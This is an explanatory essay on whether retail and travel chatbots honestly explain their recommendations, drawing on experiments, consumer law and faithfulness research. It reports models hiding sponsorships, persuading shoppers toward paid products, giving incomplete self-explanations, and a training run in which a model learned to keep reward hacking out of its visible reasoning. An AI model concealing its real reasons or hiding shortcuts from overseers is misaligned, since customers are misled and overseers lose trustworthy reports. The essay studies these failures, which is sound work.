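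A human travel agent might also show richer clients more expensive flights, and sometimes that is good service. Here the more expensive flight cost twice as much and offered nothing extra, so even a wealthy customer gained nothing by choosing it. A complete explanation would have told her that the airline pays the site and, for some models, that she seemed able to afford the flight, which few companies would want their chatbot to say.

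Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment to see what the models told customers. The customer asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor, but the models often brought up a sponsor's flight anyway. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found no false statements in the replies about any flight's cost, duration or stopovers. But when models brought up the sponsor's flight, they did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They left out the price 21% of the time, mostly because of a few older or weaker models.

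A model may treat customers well in one respect but not in another. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive flight less often than most models. In the second experiment, it always gave the price and almost never described the sponsor's flight more favorably than the one the customer had asked for, but it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

With disclosure this patchy, silence is weak evidence that nobody has paid. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's recommendations is sponsored, and the chatbot mentions the sponsorship in 35% of those cases. If a reply doesn't mention a sponsor, the chance that there is one is

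(0.2 × 0.65) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Before reading the reply, the customer should have put the probability at 0.20. A customer who expects the chatbot to follow Grice's maxims would put it near zero.

A system prompt that tells a chatbot to put customers first is poor evidence that it does. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor's flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

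### Measuring what a reply leaves out

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two of the original OpenAI models. They first wrote their software from the published description alone, and it went wrong in three ways without producing an error message.

The first problem was a limit on the length of the judge's output. Judges that reason before answering reached the limit before giving a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, compared with the roughly 65% implied by the original results. Some of the tested models also returned their answers in a field meant for reasoning, so the software stored empty replies.

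The third problem matters most to anyone checking a shop's chatbot. The judge could read the tested model's reasoning, which repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, although the customer would not have seen it. Measured concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. A check for completeness has to use exactly the text that reaches the customer.

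Judges can still disagree about the same text. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o found a concealed sponsorship in 33% of all replies, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found one in only 5%. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o for their figure of 65%, which covers only replies that raised the sponsor's flight. Maier and colleagues got a similar 72% for their ten models with the same judge. So the models probably leave out sponsorship often, but the rate depends on what counts as telling the customer. A phrase such as "our partner airline" might count as disclosure for one judge and not another.

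The main finding held up better. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight in 47% of trials, and all ten did so more often for apparently wealthy customers. Maier and colleagues also report a value of 0.81 for GPT-3.5's baseline tendency to choose the sponsor, close to the original 0.86. That match may be a coincidence, because the 0.81 is on a log-odds scale, where it corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while Wu and colleagues describe their values as rates.

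A more informative test varied the customer's stated wealth and the site's commission. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsor's flight about 71% of the time when the customer had $5,000 and about 90% when the customer had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. An explanation that cited the airline's sponsorship and the customer's wealth would therefore have been better than one that cited a high commission.

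### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then added one short request to the customer's message and measured how often the ten open-weight models still chose the sponsor.

| Request added | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
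| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The request to disregard instructions is a rough counterfactual test. It removed more than 90% of the sponsored recommendations, which suggests that the line in the system prompt had caused most of them.

The request for a table had the largest effect, but the table itself may have contributed little. The same request included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4%. A customer who wants good headphones for the train can't use this instruction as easily, because the cheapest pair is probably not the one she wants.

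A table also can't include products that the language model never received. In the flight experiments, the sponsorship was in the system prompt, and the model received both flights. If a shop instead adds the payment to its ranker's scores, as in the headphones example, a better rival may be missing from the shortlist that the model receives.

Maier and colleagues regard teaching people to make such requests as the best available response, partly because it is cheap. It helps only people who already suspect a problem, and it changes the recommendation without revealing why the chatbot would otherwise have made a different one. Maier and colleagues accept that it does little for the most vulnerable. When instructed in the system prompt to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them to a customer in financial distress in all 200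 trials.

### Shoppers who don't notice

The flight customers were simulated, so those experiments can't show whether real people would spot the steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, believing they would receive it. The software made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

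Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
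| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the unlabelled persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. On average, about 80% of the books those people named really were promoted, which gives the overall score of 17.9%. The score is therefore low mainly because most people didn't notice the promotion.

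The labels had surprisingly little effect. They lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so they might have cut it by 12 points or not at all. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others, because Salvi and colleagues tested the labels in a second study the following month.

The chatbot's wording helps to explain why a label was not enough. Salvi and colleagues compared how the persuading chatbot, without labels, described sponsored books and other books in the same conversation. It was 65 percentage points more likely to tie the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. It was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly. The descriptions hardly changed when labels were present.

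The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they can't have suited readers better on average than the others. The instruction to promote a book led the chatbot to recommend it and to find personal reasons for doing so. A reader who saw the "Sponsored" label learned that someone had a stake in promoting the book, but not that this was also why the chatbot wrote the sentence about her tastes.

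Readers were most likely to end up with a sponsored book when the chatbot had put caveats on the alternatives. This is a correlation, because Salvi and colleagues did not control which techniques the chatbot used in each conversation. It still suggests that checking the reasons for the recommended product is not enough, because an explanation can also be incomplete if it leaves out the alternatives' strengths.

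When people were offered a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. After learning which books were sponsored, a net of only about 5% of people in the persuading conditions switched from the book to the dollar. The shop's owner could cite these figures as a sign that people were happy with their choices, but they don't show whether the steering led people away from a different book they would have preferred.

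The experiment has other limits. E-books are cheap, and people might be more careful with a $300 purchase. The persuading chatbot also had explicit instructions to persuade. A chatbot that only listed sponsored products first had little effect, at least with five books displayed.

### Brand names and sales copy

A brand name can influence a chatbot's recommendation without being mentioned, even when nobody has paid the shop. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three language models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product carried a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

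In such a trial, a chatbot might say that it chose the cream for its rating and ingredients. That description of the cream would be accurate, but all ten products shared those features and differed only in brand, so the rating and ingredients could not explain the choice.

The advantage disappears once the products differ even slightly. Chu and Hou estimate that in head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed a lead of only 0.075 stars to win half the time. Across 14,395 trials, the products' ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' rankings, a product's position in the list for 6.5%, and its brand for 1.2%. Brand therefore matters mainly when products are nearly tied, as some on a shop's shortlist may well be. Few customers would guess that the order of the list also affects the ranking.

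A seller can also affect the choice through the product description. Chu and Hou kept all specifications equal and added sales copy to one invented brand. When the copy cited a made-up clinical trial, the models chose that brand over the real one in 73% of cases, compared with about 4% without such copy. When the copy claimed that stock was running out, they chose the invented brand in only 12% of cases.

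Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, found a similar weakness with popularity. They gave four models shopping tasks in which one product met all of the customer's requirements and the others each missed one. When they added a line to one of the weaker products claiming high sales, the share of tasks in which GPT-4o picked the right product fell from 86% to 66.5%. The other three models each dropped by at least 18 points. Adding a warning about such bias to the system prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop from 19.5 points to 8.5.

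If the chatbot then says "it's very popular", its explanation may be faithful, because the claim influenced the choice, but it is incomplete because it leaves out where the claim came from. "The seller says it's very popular" would give the customer a much better idea of how far to trust the claim.

The quality gap in these tests was small by design. In a related test on job applicants, Tang and colleagues widened the gap between the best candidate and the others, and planted claims then had almost no effect on GPT-4o. So these influences probably have the most effect when a customer would be nearly as well off with either product, though the choice would still matter a great deal to the sellers.

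### A paid interest in the question

A chatbot's question can steer a recommendation before any products are ranked. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how with another headphone example. Two pairs have the following scores out of ten. Li doesn't name the first feature, so it is labelled "sound" here.

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
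| First pair | 9 | 4 | 6 | $103 |
| Second pair | 4 | 10 | 6 | $114 |

The maker of the second pair is the sponsor. The chatbot asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Imagine a customer who gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery 0.10. She truthfully answers "comfort", and the chatbot recommends the second pair. To find its value to her, Li multiplies each score by her weight, adds up the results, divides by ten and subtracts a small amount for the higher price:

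(0.68 × 4 + 0.22 × 10 + 0.10 × 6) / 10 − 11/400 ≈ 0.525

The first pair would have been worth 0.760 to her. A customer who puts a weight of 0.68 on comfort and 0.22 on sound would give the same answer to the question, but the second pair is the better choice for that customer. The recommender cannot distinguish between the two customers from the conversation.

The explanation "I recommend this pair because comfort matters more to you than battery life" is true of both the product and the customer. It is also faithful to the last step, because the component that chose the headphones used her answer and had no information about the sponsor. Removing the sponsorship from that component's input would therefore change nothing. The sponsor's payment affected the recommendation earlier, by keeping the chatbot from asking her about sound.

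Li tested this on 40 cases with simulated customers and other kinds of product. A language model chose the sponsor's product in 40% of cases when the questions were neutral, and in 70% when the system that wrote the questions was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but told the system to stay helpful, changed no choices. The experiment shows that the method works when someone uses it deliberately, but it isn't evidence that shops use it.

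A language model acting as judge missed the steering in all 20 of the steered recommendations it examined. It found every one consistent with the customer's answers, although in five of them she would have been noticeably better off with a different choice. A separate check, on whether the question covered the features that distinguished the products, flagged all 20. Anyone judging whether an explanation is complete therefore needs to look at the whole conversation, including what the chatbot didn't ask.

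### What a customer can demand to be told

In the European Union, the main rules on half-truths in selling are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, confirms that the directive covers every type of trader that targets EU consumers. It therefore applies to a shop that sells only its own goods. Under Article 6 of the directive, a presentation can be misleading even if its facts are correct. Article 7 prohibits leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead to a purchase they would not otherwise have made. This is close to the definition of completeness above.

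These articles allow an authority or a court to act against a misleading practice, but usually long after the sale, and only once somebody has discovered the omission. They don't entitle a customer to an answer when she asks "why this one?".

Point 11a of the directive's blacklist, added by a 2019 amendment, prohibits search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. The wording is not limited to marketplaces, so it appears to cover a shop that takes money from manufacturers to rank their products higher. It is less clear whether a single suggestion in a chat counts as a "search result". Point 11a probably doesn't apply when a shop favours its own brand because it earns more on it, since nobody has paid for the ranking.

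Other EU rules require some companies to publish how they rank products. The 2019 amendment requires general information about the main ranking parameters and their relative importance, but only where people can search for offers from different traders or from other consumers. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count for more than others. An online platform here means a service that publishes information its users supply, such as a marketplace that publishes its sellers' listings. Neither rule covers a shop that offers only its own goods, and the Digital Services Act exempts most small companies from Article 27.

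A marketplace that follows these rules perfectly still doesn't explain any particular recommendation. Suppose the invented shop published its parameters in order of weight: similarity to the customer's history, star ratings, promotion. The list would be accurate, but it would be the same for everyone. For the customer with the train journey, the first item would be an input that counted against headphones A, and the last would be the promotion, which put A ahead of B. Another customer, with a similarity of 0.90 to A and 0.50 to B, would get A with or without the promotion. Neither customer could tell from the list whether the promotion had changed her recommendation.

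The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an individual explanation. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which also gave counterfactual explanations some legal backing. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

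This right applies to all shops, but it covers only fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a phone contract qualified. Suggesting headphones almost certainly doesn't, but the right could apply if the same chatbot decided whether the customer may pay in instalments.

The right also concerns the use of personal data. The counterfactual explanations that the court accepted describe changes to that data, and a payment from a manufacturer is not the customer's personal data. A shop could perhaps satisfy this part of the ruling with a true statement about her purchase history, without mentioning the payment.

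Another part of Article 15 is more useful for guesses about the customer. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whatever the company uses it for, and this can include conclusions such as "probably high income". If the language model makes a guess during a reply and nobody stores it, there is nothing to copy. EU consumer law also requires online traders, including those selling their own goods, to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, though they don't have to explain how. The rule concerns the price of a given product, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that shows richer customers more expensive products.

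In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices by most businesses, including shops that sell their own goods. According to the commission's 1983 policy statement, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choice. In 2020, the commission settled with LendEDU, a comparison website it had accused of selling places in rankings presented as objective. That case seems fairly similar to a chatbot saying it chose a product for its fit when a payment decided the choice. But Section 5 doesn't give customers a right to an explanation or let them sue, though many state consumer laws allow private claims.

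*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a customer-service chatbot. The airline's chatbot had told a man travelling after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications for completed trips. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

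The ruling supports the view that a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements, as it is for the rest of its website, even when the company sells only its own services. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. The case also involved a false statement about a policy and a loss that was easy to calculate. A customer who got a true but incomplete reason for buying headphones would have a harder case, since she would need to show that the omission misled her and how much she lost as a result.

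| Rule | What it offers the customer | Covers a shop selling only its own goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Articles 6 and 7 | Protection against misleading statements and omissions | yes |
| The same directive, point 11a | Notice of payments for a higher place in search results | apparently, if others pay for the ranking |
| EU rules on ranking in consumer searches | Main ranking parameters | no |
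| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of the recommender | no |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of certain automated decisions | yes, but a product suggestion rarely qualifies |
| EU rule on personalised prices | Notice that a price is personalised | yes |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Protection against deception, enforced by the commission | yes |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Compensation for relying on a false statement | yes, but it doesn't bind other courts |

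On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, with new rules for digital selling. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms, so the proposal would also cover shops that sell their own goods. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

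The proposal would also restrict the use of guesses about customers, though narrowly. It would prohibit harmful prices based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. Parliament and the member states had not taken positions by mid-November, and the rules would not apply until a year after entering into force.

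In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal, which also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The same objection applies to Maier and colleagues' comparison table, because a customer won't think to ask for the table unless she already knows that a sponsor may be involved.

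## Whether the chatbot can report its own reasons

A customer who suspects that an explanation leaves something out can ask the chatbot, "Why this pair? Did anyone pay you to suggest it?" The chatbot will nearly always answer, but the answer is useful only if the language model has some access to the relevant facts and those facts affect what it writes.

### A shortlist without scores

In the invented shop, the language model receives headphones A and B in order but without their scores, so it can only guess why A is first. Imagine a second shop with the same language model and the same products. Its ranker has no promotion bonus and puts A first because A sold best last week. The language model in the second shop receives exactly the same text as the one in the first, so it gives the same explanations equally often. If E is any explanation the chatbot might give, then

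P(E | A is first because of a payment) / P(E | A is first because of its sales) = 1

A ratio of 1 means E is no evidence either way. A customer who put the chance of a payment at 30% before asking should still put it at 30% afterwards, even if the chatbot answers "nobody paid for this". The model may have learned from its training texts how shops usually rank products, and its guess may be right, but it would make the same guess in both shops.

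A more capable model would have the same problem, because it would receive the same text. The argument no longer applies if the ranker passes on its scores, because the texts then differ. The prompt contains a line such as "promotion: 0.200", which the model can repeat to the customer, though it may not. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, the prompt included the sponsorship, but most replies that brought up a sponsor's flight didn't mention the sponsorship.

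### The step the language model performs

Choosing one product from the shortlist is different, because the language model's own computation determines the choice. Suppose the model receives ten pairs of headphones and recommends the third. The cause may be the customer's remark about the train, or it may be something nobody would call a reason, such as the product's place in the list. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) had a small Llama model compare pairs of cars in both orders. In about a quarter of cases, it chose whichever car came first.

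A model can explain a recommendation in a self-explanation, which it writes afterwards, usually because somebody asked for one. It can also write a reasoning trace while working towards the recommendation, though the customer often doesn't see it. Unlike a self-explanation, the trace can affect the recommendation, because its words become part of the text from which the model produces its answer. But a trace can still list good points of a product that the model would have recommended anyway, for instance because the system prompt favours it.

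In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that self-explanations can be faithful at all. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about how that process reached the answer. This means accurate self-reports aren't guaranteed, but they are still possible. The model processes the original prompt again when it writes the explanation, so whatever affected its answer could also affect the explanation, though only experiments can settle whether it does.

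Asking for an explanation can change the decision. A chatbot that must always give a reason may recommend a different product from one that doesn't have to. Anyone who tests a shop's chatbot should therefore keep the request for a reason in the prompt on every run.

### Planting a cause

Because it is hard to find out what made a model choose something, researchers add an influence on purpose. They ask the model a question with and without a cue that should be irrelevant. If the answer changes, they know the cue was one cause and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

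Miles Turpin and colleagues established this test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning contained arguments that A was correct and no reference to the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length before answering.

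In a 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues, nine of eleven leading models rarely acknowledged a user's suggestion that had changed their answer. The researchers also measured the opposite error, in which a model credits a suggestion that made no difference. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but it also credited 65% of those that hadn't. A chatbot that always said "I chose this because of what you told me" would pass a test for omissions, but the customer couldn't tell from this explanation whether their input had affected the recommendation.

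A shop could run the test by adding the label "staff pick" to headphones B. Suppose the chatbot recommends B in 30 of 100 runs without the label and in 70 of 100 with it. If the label never puts the model off B, the share of the 70 recommendations that depend on the label is

(70 − 30) / 70 ≈ 57%

A faithful chatbot would mention the label in about 57% of the replies that recommend B. If it mentions the label in 5% of them and praises the sound quality in the rest, most of the explanations that should mention the label omit it.

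Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the input. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, and even a deleted comma can change an answer. The shop can deal with the first problem by repeating each run. To deal with the second, it can add a label that should have no effect, such as "item 2", as a control and measure how much the recommendations change. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the test shows that a model left out a cause, but not whether it could have reported the cause if asked about it directly.

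### What the reasoning trace contains, and what reaches the customer

A model can acknowledge a cause in its reasoning and still leave it out of its answer to the user. Zhou and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, with sentences such as "that suggestion is shaping my answer here". After training, the acknowledgments in the reasoning distinguished suggestions that mattered from those that didn't with an average accuracy of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.50. For the final answers, accuracy stayed at 0.50 because the model left out every influential suggestion. A shop's chatbot could likewise acknowledge the influence of a staff-pick label in its reasoning, where an engineer could read it, but tell the customer only about sound quality.

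Traces are therefore more useful to a shop that audits its own chatbot than to its customers. They remain useful only if training doesn't teach the model to keep things out of them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this went wrong. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

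The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period, so a drop in shortcuts can't explain why the model wrote about them less. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This points to the penalty as the cause. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training.

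A shop could unintentionally train its chatbot to omit its real reasons. Suppose reviewers don't want the chatbot to favour sponsors, so they give low marks to any reasoning trace that contains "this brand pays us a commission". Training on those marks could teach the model to keep favouring sponsors without mentioning the commission. The shop would do better to penalise the biased recommendations and not the wording of the trace.

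### "I would have chosen B if ..."

A chatbot can also explain a choice by stating what would have changed it. Such a statement is easier to check than most self-explanations because it specifies a test. If the chatbot writes "I would have recommended B if it had a longer battery life", an engineer can increase the battery life in B's description, run the request again, and see whether the chatbot recommends B.

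Harry Mayne and colleagues reported in 2025, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, that models are poor at identifying the smallest change to an input that would change their answer. Models that were free to make any change usually made one that altered their answer but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they often made one too small to have any effect. An explanation such as "I would have chosen B if A cost $900" is probably true, but it doesn't help a customer comparing two products at around $100.

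*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* measured how much such explanations improve with model size. Ten open models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), classified texts such as film reviews. Each model then tried to make the smallest edit that would change its own classification, and classified the edited text. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that changed the classification. At that rate, an eightfold increase in size would add about 36 points, as long as there is room for improvement.

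The wording of the prompt also affected the explanations. In one condition, the model first had to identify the main evidence for its classification and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. Asking for the evidence first had made the explanations more convincing but less accurate. A shop that tells its chatbot to "first list the key reasons" may get the same result.

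Newer commercial models also make mistakes when asked what would change their answers. Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model whether two records described the same item, and which changes to the records would reverse the answer. When the proposed changes applied to whole fields, such as a product's model number, 63% to 81% of them reversed the answer. Methods that found changes by altering the records and rerunning the model succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases.

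In these experiments, the model that explained the decision had also made it. The headphones example is harder, because the ranker makes most of the decision. The chatbot would be wrong to tell the customer "I would have recommended B if A had only four stars", because A would still score 0.740 to B's 0.676. The language model can't work that out without the ranker's weights.

### Describing a method that never ran

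A customer might also ask how the chatbot compared the products. Similarly, Teofili and colleagues asked each of their three models to describe, as precisely as a formula, how it had scored the influence of each part of the records. They collected 20 answers from each model.

ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had used LIME, a method that hides parts of the input, reruns the model many times and fits a simple formula to the results. It supplied the equations but hadn't made any of those runs, and in some answers it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb, in which fields that differ between the records count against a match, and said it had not run the full LIME procedure. The Llama model described a different method from one answer to the next, and several of these methods were unrelated.

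None of the three had used a formal procedure to measure influence. Claude's answers were the most candid, but even a consistent description of a rule of thumb doesn't show that the rule produced the scores. A shop's chatbot that writes "I compared all ten pairs on comfort, battery life and price" may likewise be describing how a careful salesperson would choose.

With two of the three prompt styles, Claude's scores matched what had influenced its decisions much better when the decision was right than when it was wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of this gap, and the other two models had almost none. Still, at least one leading model's explanations can be least accurate when its recommendation is bad, which is when a customer most needs an accurate explanation.

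### Predicting the chatbot's next answer

Some researchers set aside what caused an answer and ask whether the explanation helps people predict the model's other answers. They call this counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model would answer an altered question. The person makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it, and the usefulness of the explanation is

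accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. For example, a predictor might see a model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and have to predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and two other language models made most of the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger one by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer helped no more than an explanation written afterwards. People also predicted GPT-4's answers better with explanations.

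Part of the weaker predictor's gain may have come simply from explanations making it more willing to make a prediction. Without explanations, it was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of altered question, which is worse than tossing a coin, probably because it often declined to predict.

An explanation can also improve predictions without identifying the cause of an answer. If a model writes that cheetahs reach about 110 km/h, a reader learns that it has this fact available and can better predict its answer about the sports car. The model may still have answered the original question from memory.

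The headphones sentence shows how useful an unfaithful explanation can be by this measure. Someone who believes that the shop recommends products for their similarity to the customer's history and their star ratings, and who knows how the shop weights the two, can predict the order of most pairs of headphones. If the shop promotes one pair in ten at random, the chance that two randomly chosen pairs are either both promoted or both unpromoted is

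0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

In 82% of cases, the bonus doesn't affect the order, and the prediction is right. In the other 18%, the prediction is wrong only if the unpromoted pair would have won by less than the 0.2 bonus. The sentence therefore supports correct predictions at least 82% of the time. But for A and B, someone relying on it would predict that the shop will recommend B.

Customers also see the products that came first rather than random pairs, and promoted products come first more often than their share of the catalogue would suggest. A test of simulatability should therefore report results separately for cases in which exactly one product is promoted. An average over all cases would hide the failures that matter most to the customer.

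Customers may ask about the chatbot's general habits, such as whether it tends to favour sponsored products. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour in nine areas, including flattery and reward hacking. The self-descriptions scored 0.04 on average. Replacing a model's self-description with the average of other models' self-descriptions raised the score to 0.10, so the models' descriptions of themselves contained little that was specific to them. An outside analyst who forecast a model's behaviour from its record scored 0.30. A shop that wants to know whether its chatbot favours sponsors would therefore do better to count its past recommendations than to ask it.

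### Training a model to report what influenced it

Researchers can also train models to explain their choices, using examples where the correct report is known. *Self-Interpretability*, the study in which researchers gave two OpenAI models hidden preferences and then asked about them, includes such an experiment.

Each model had learned the randomly drawn weights of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, only from examples of the characters' choices. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for 50 characters and asked them to report the weights for the other 50. The correlation between the weights the models reported and those their choices revealed rose from about 0.5 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the researchers found in studies of people was about 0.80.

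The training also helped with new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and the smaller model's from 0.40 to 0.70. This is encouraging for shops, because nobody knows in advance which weights a chatbot applies to comfort or price. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights, because a model's ordinary preferences mostly follow common sense, and it could report them fairly well by describing what most buyers want. The second round of training may partly have taught the models to express such guesses as numbers.

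*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the first part of this experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. Even small models soon learned to make the right choices, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its preferences accurately. Its choices were already good before its reports were, and with more training on choices alone, its choices improved modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the accuracy of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83. A chatbot can therefore make good recommendations without being able to explain them, and a shop that switches to a smaller model to save money could lose accurate explanations without noticing any change in the recommendations.

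Zhou and colleagues trained models on a task closer to the one a shop faces: reporting whether a particular piece of information changed the answer. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that comes with extra information, such as a user's suggestion, and ends with a line stating what it relied on.
2. The software reruns the question without the information to find out whether it made a difference.
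3. The software corrects the final line where necessary and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.
4. The model trains on the corrected answers.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B credited none of the suggestions that had changed its answer. Afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of those that had made no difference. Its average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the corrected lines among the answers, accuracy was only 0.50, so the improvement came from the content of the corrections, not from practice in writing such lines. Instructing the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer gave an accuracy of 0.51.

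The training carried over to some kinds of information that it hadn't included, but not to all. The training examples covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and answers from another AI. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in reporting the influence of tags attached to a question rose from 0.51 to 0.75, but its accuracy for notes in the system prompt only rose from 0.62 to 0.63. Training on users' suggestions alone lowered its accuracy for tool output from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to nothing.

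In a shop's chatbot, the ranker's shortlist reaches the model much as a tool's output does, so this training might help the model report that the order of the list affected its choice. The training hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, which is where an instruction such as "mention our own brand first" appears. Zhou and colleagues didn't include system-prompt notes in the training, so it is unclear whether including them would solve the problem.

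The difference matters most when the chatbot reports that nothing influenced it. Suppose a piece of information decides one answer in five. After training, a small DeepSeek model missed 7% of the influential suggestions from users and wrongly credited 20% of the others. If it reports no influence, the chance that a user's suggestion decided the answer is

(0.2 × 0.07) / (0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 0.02

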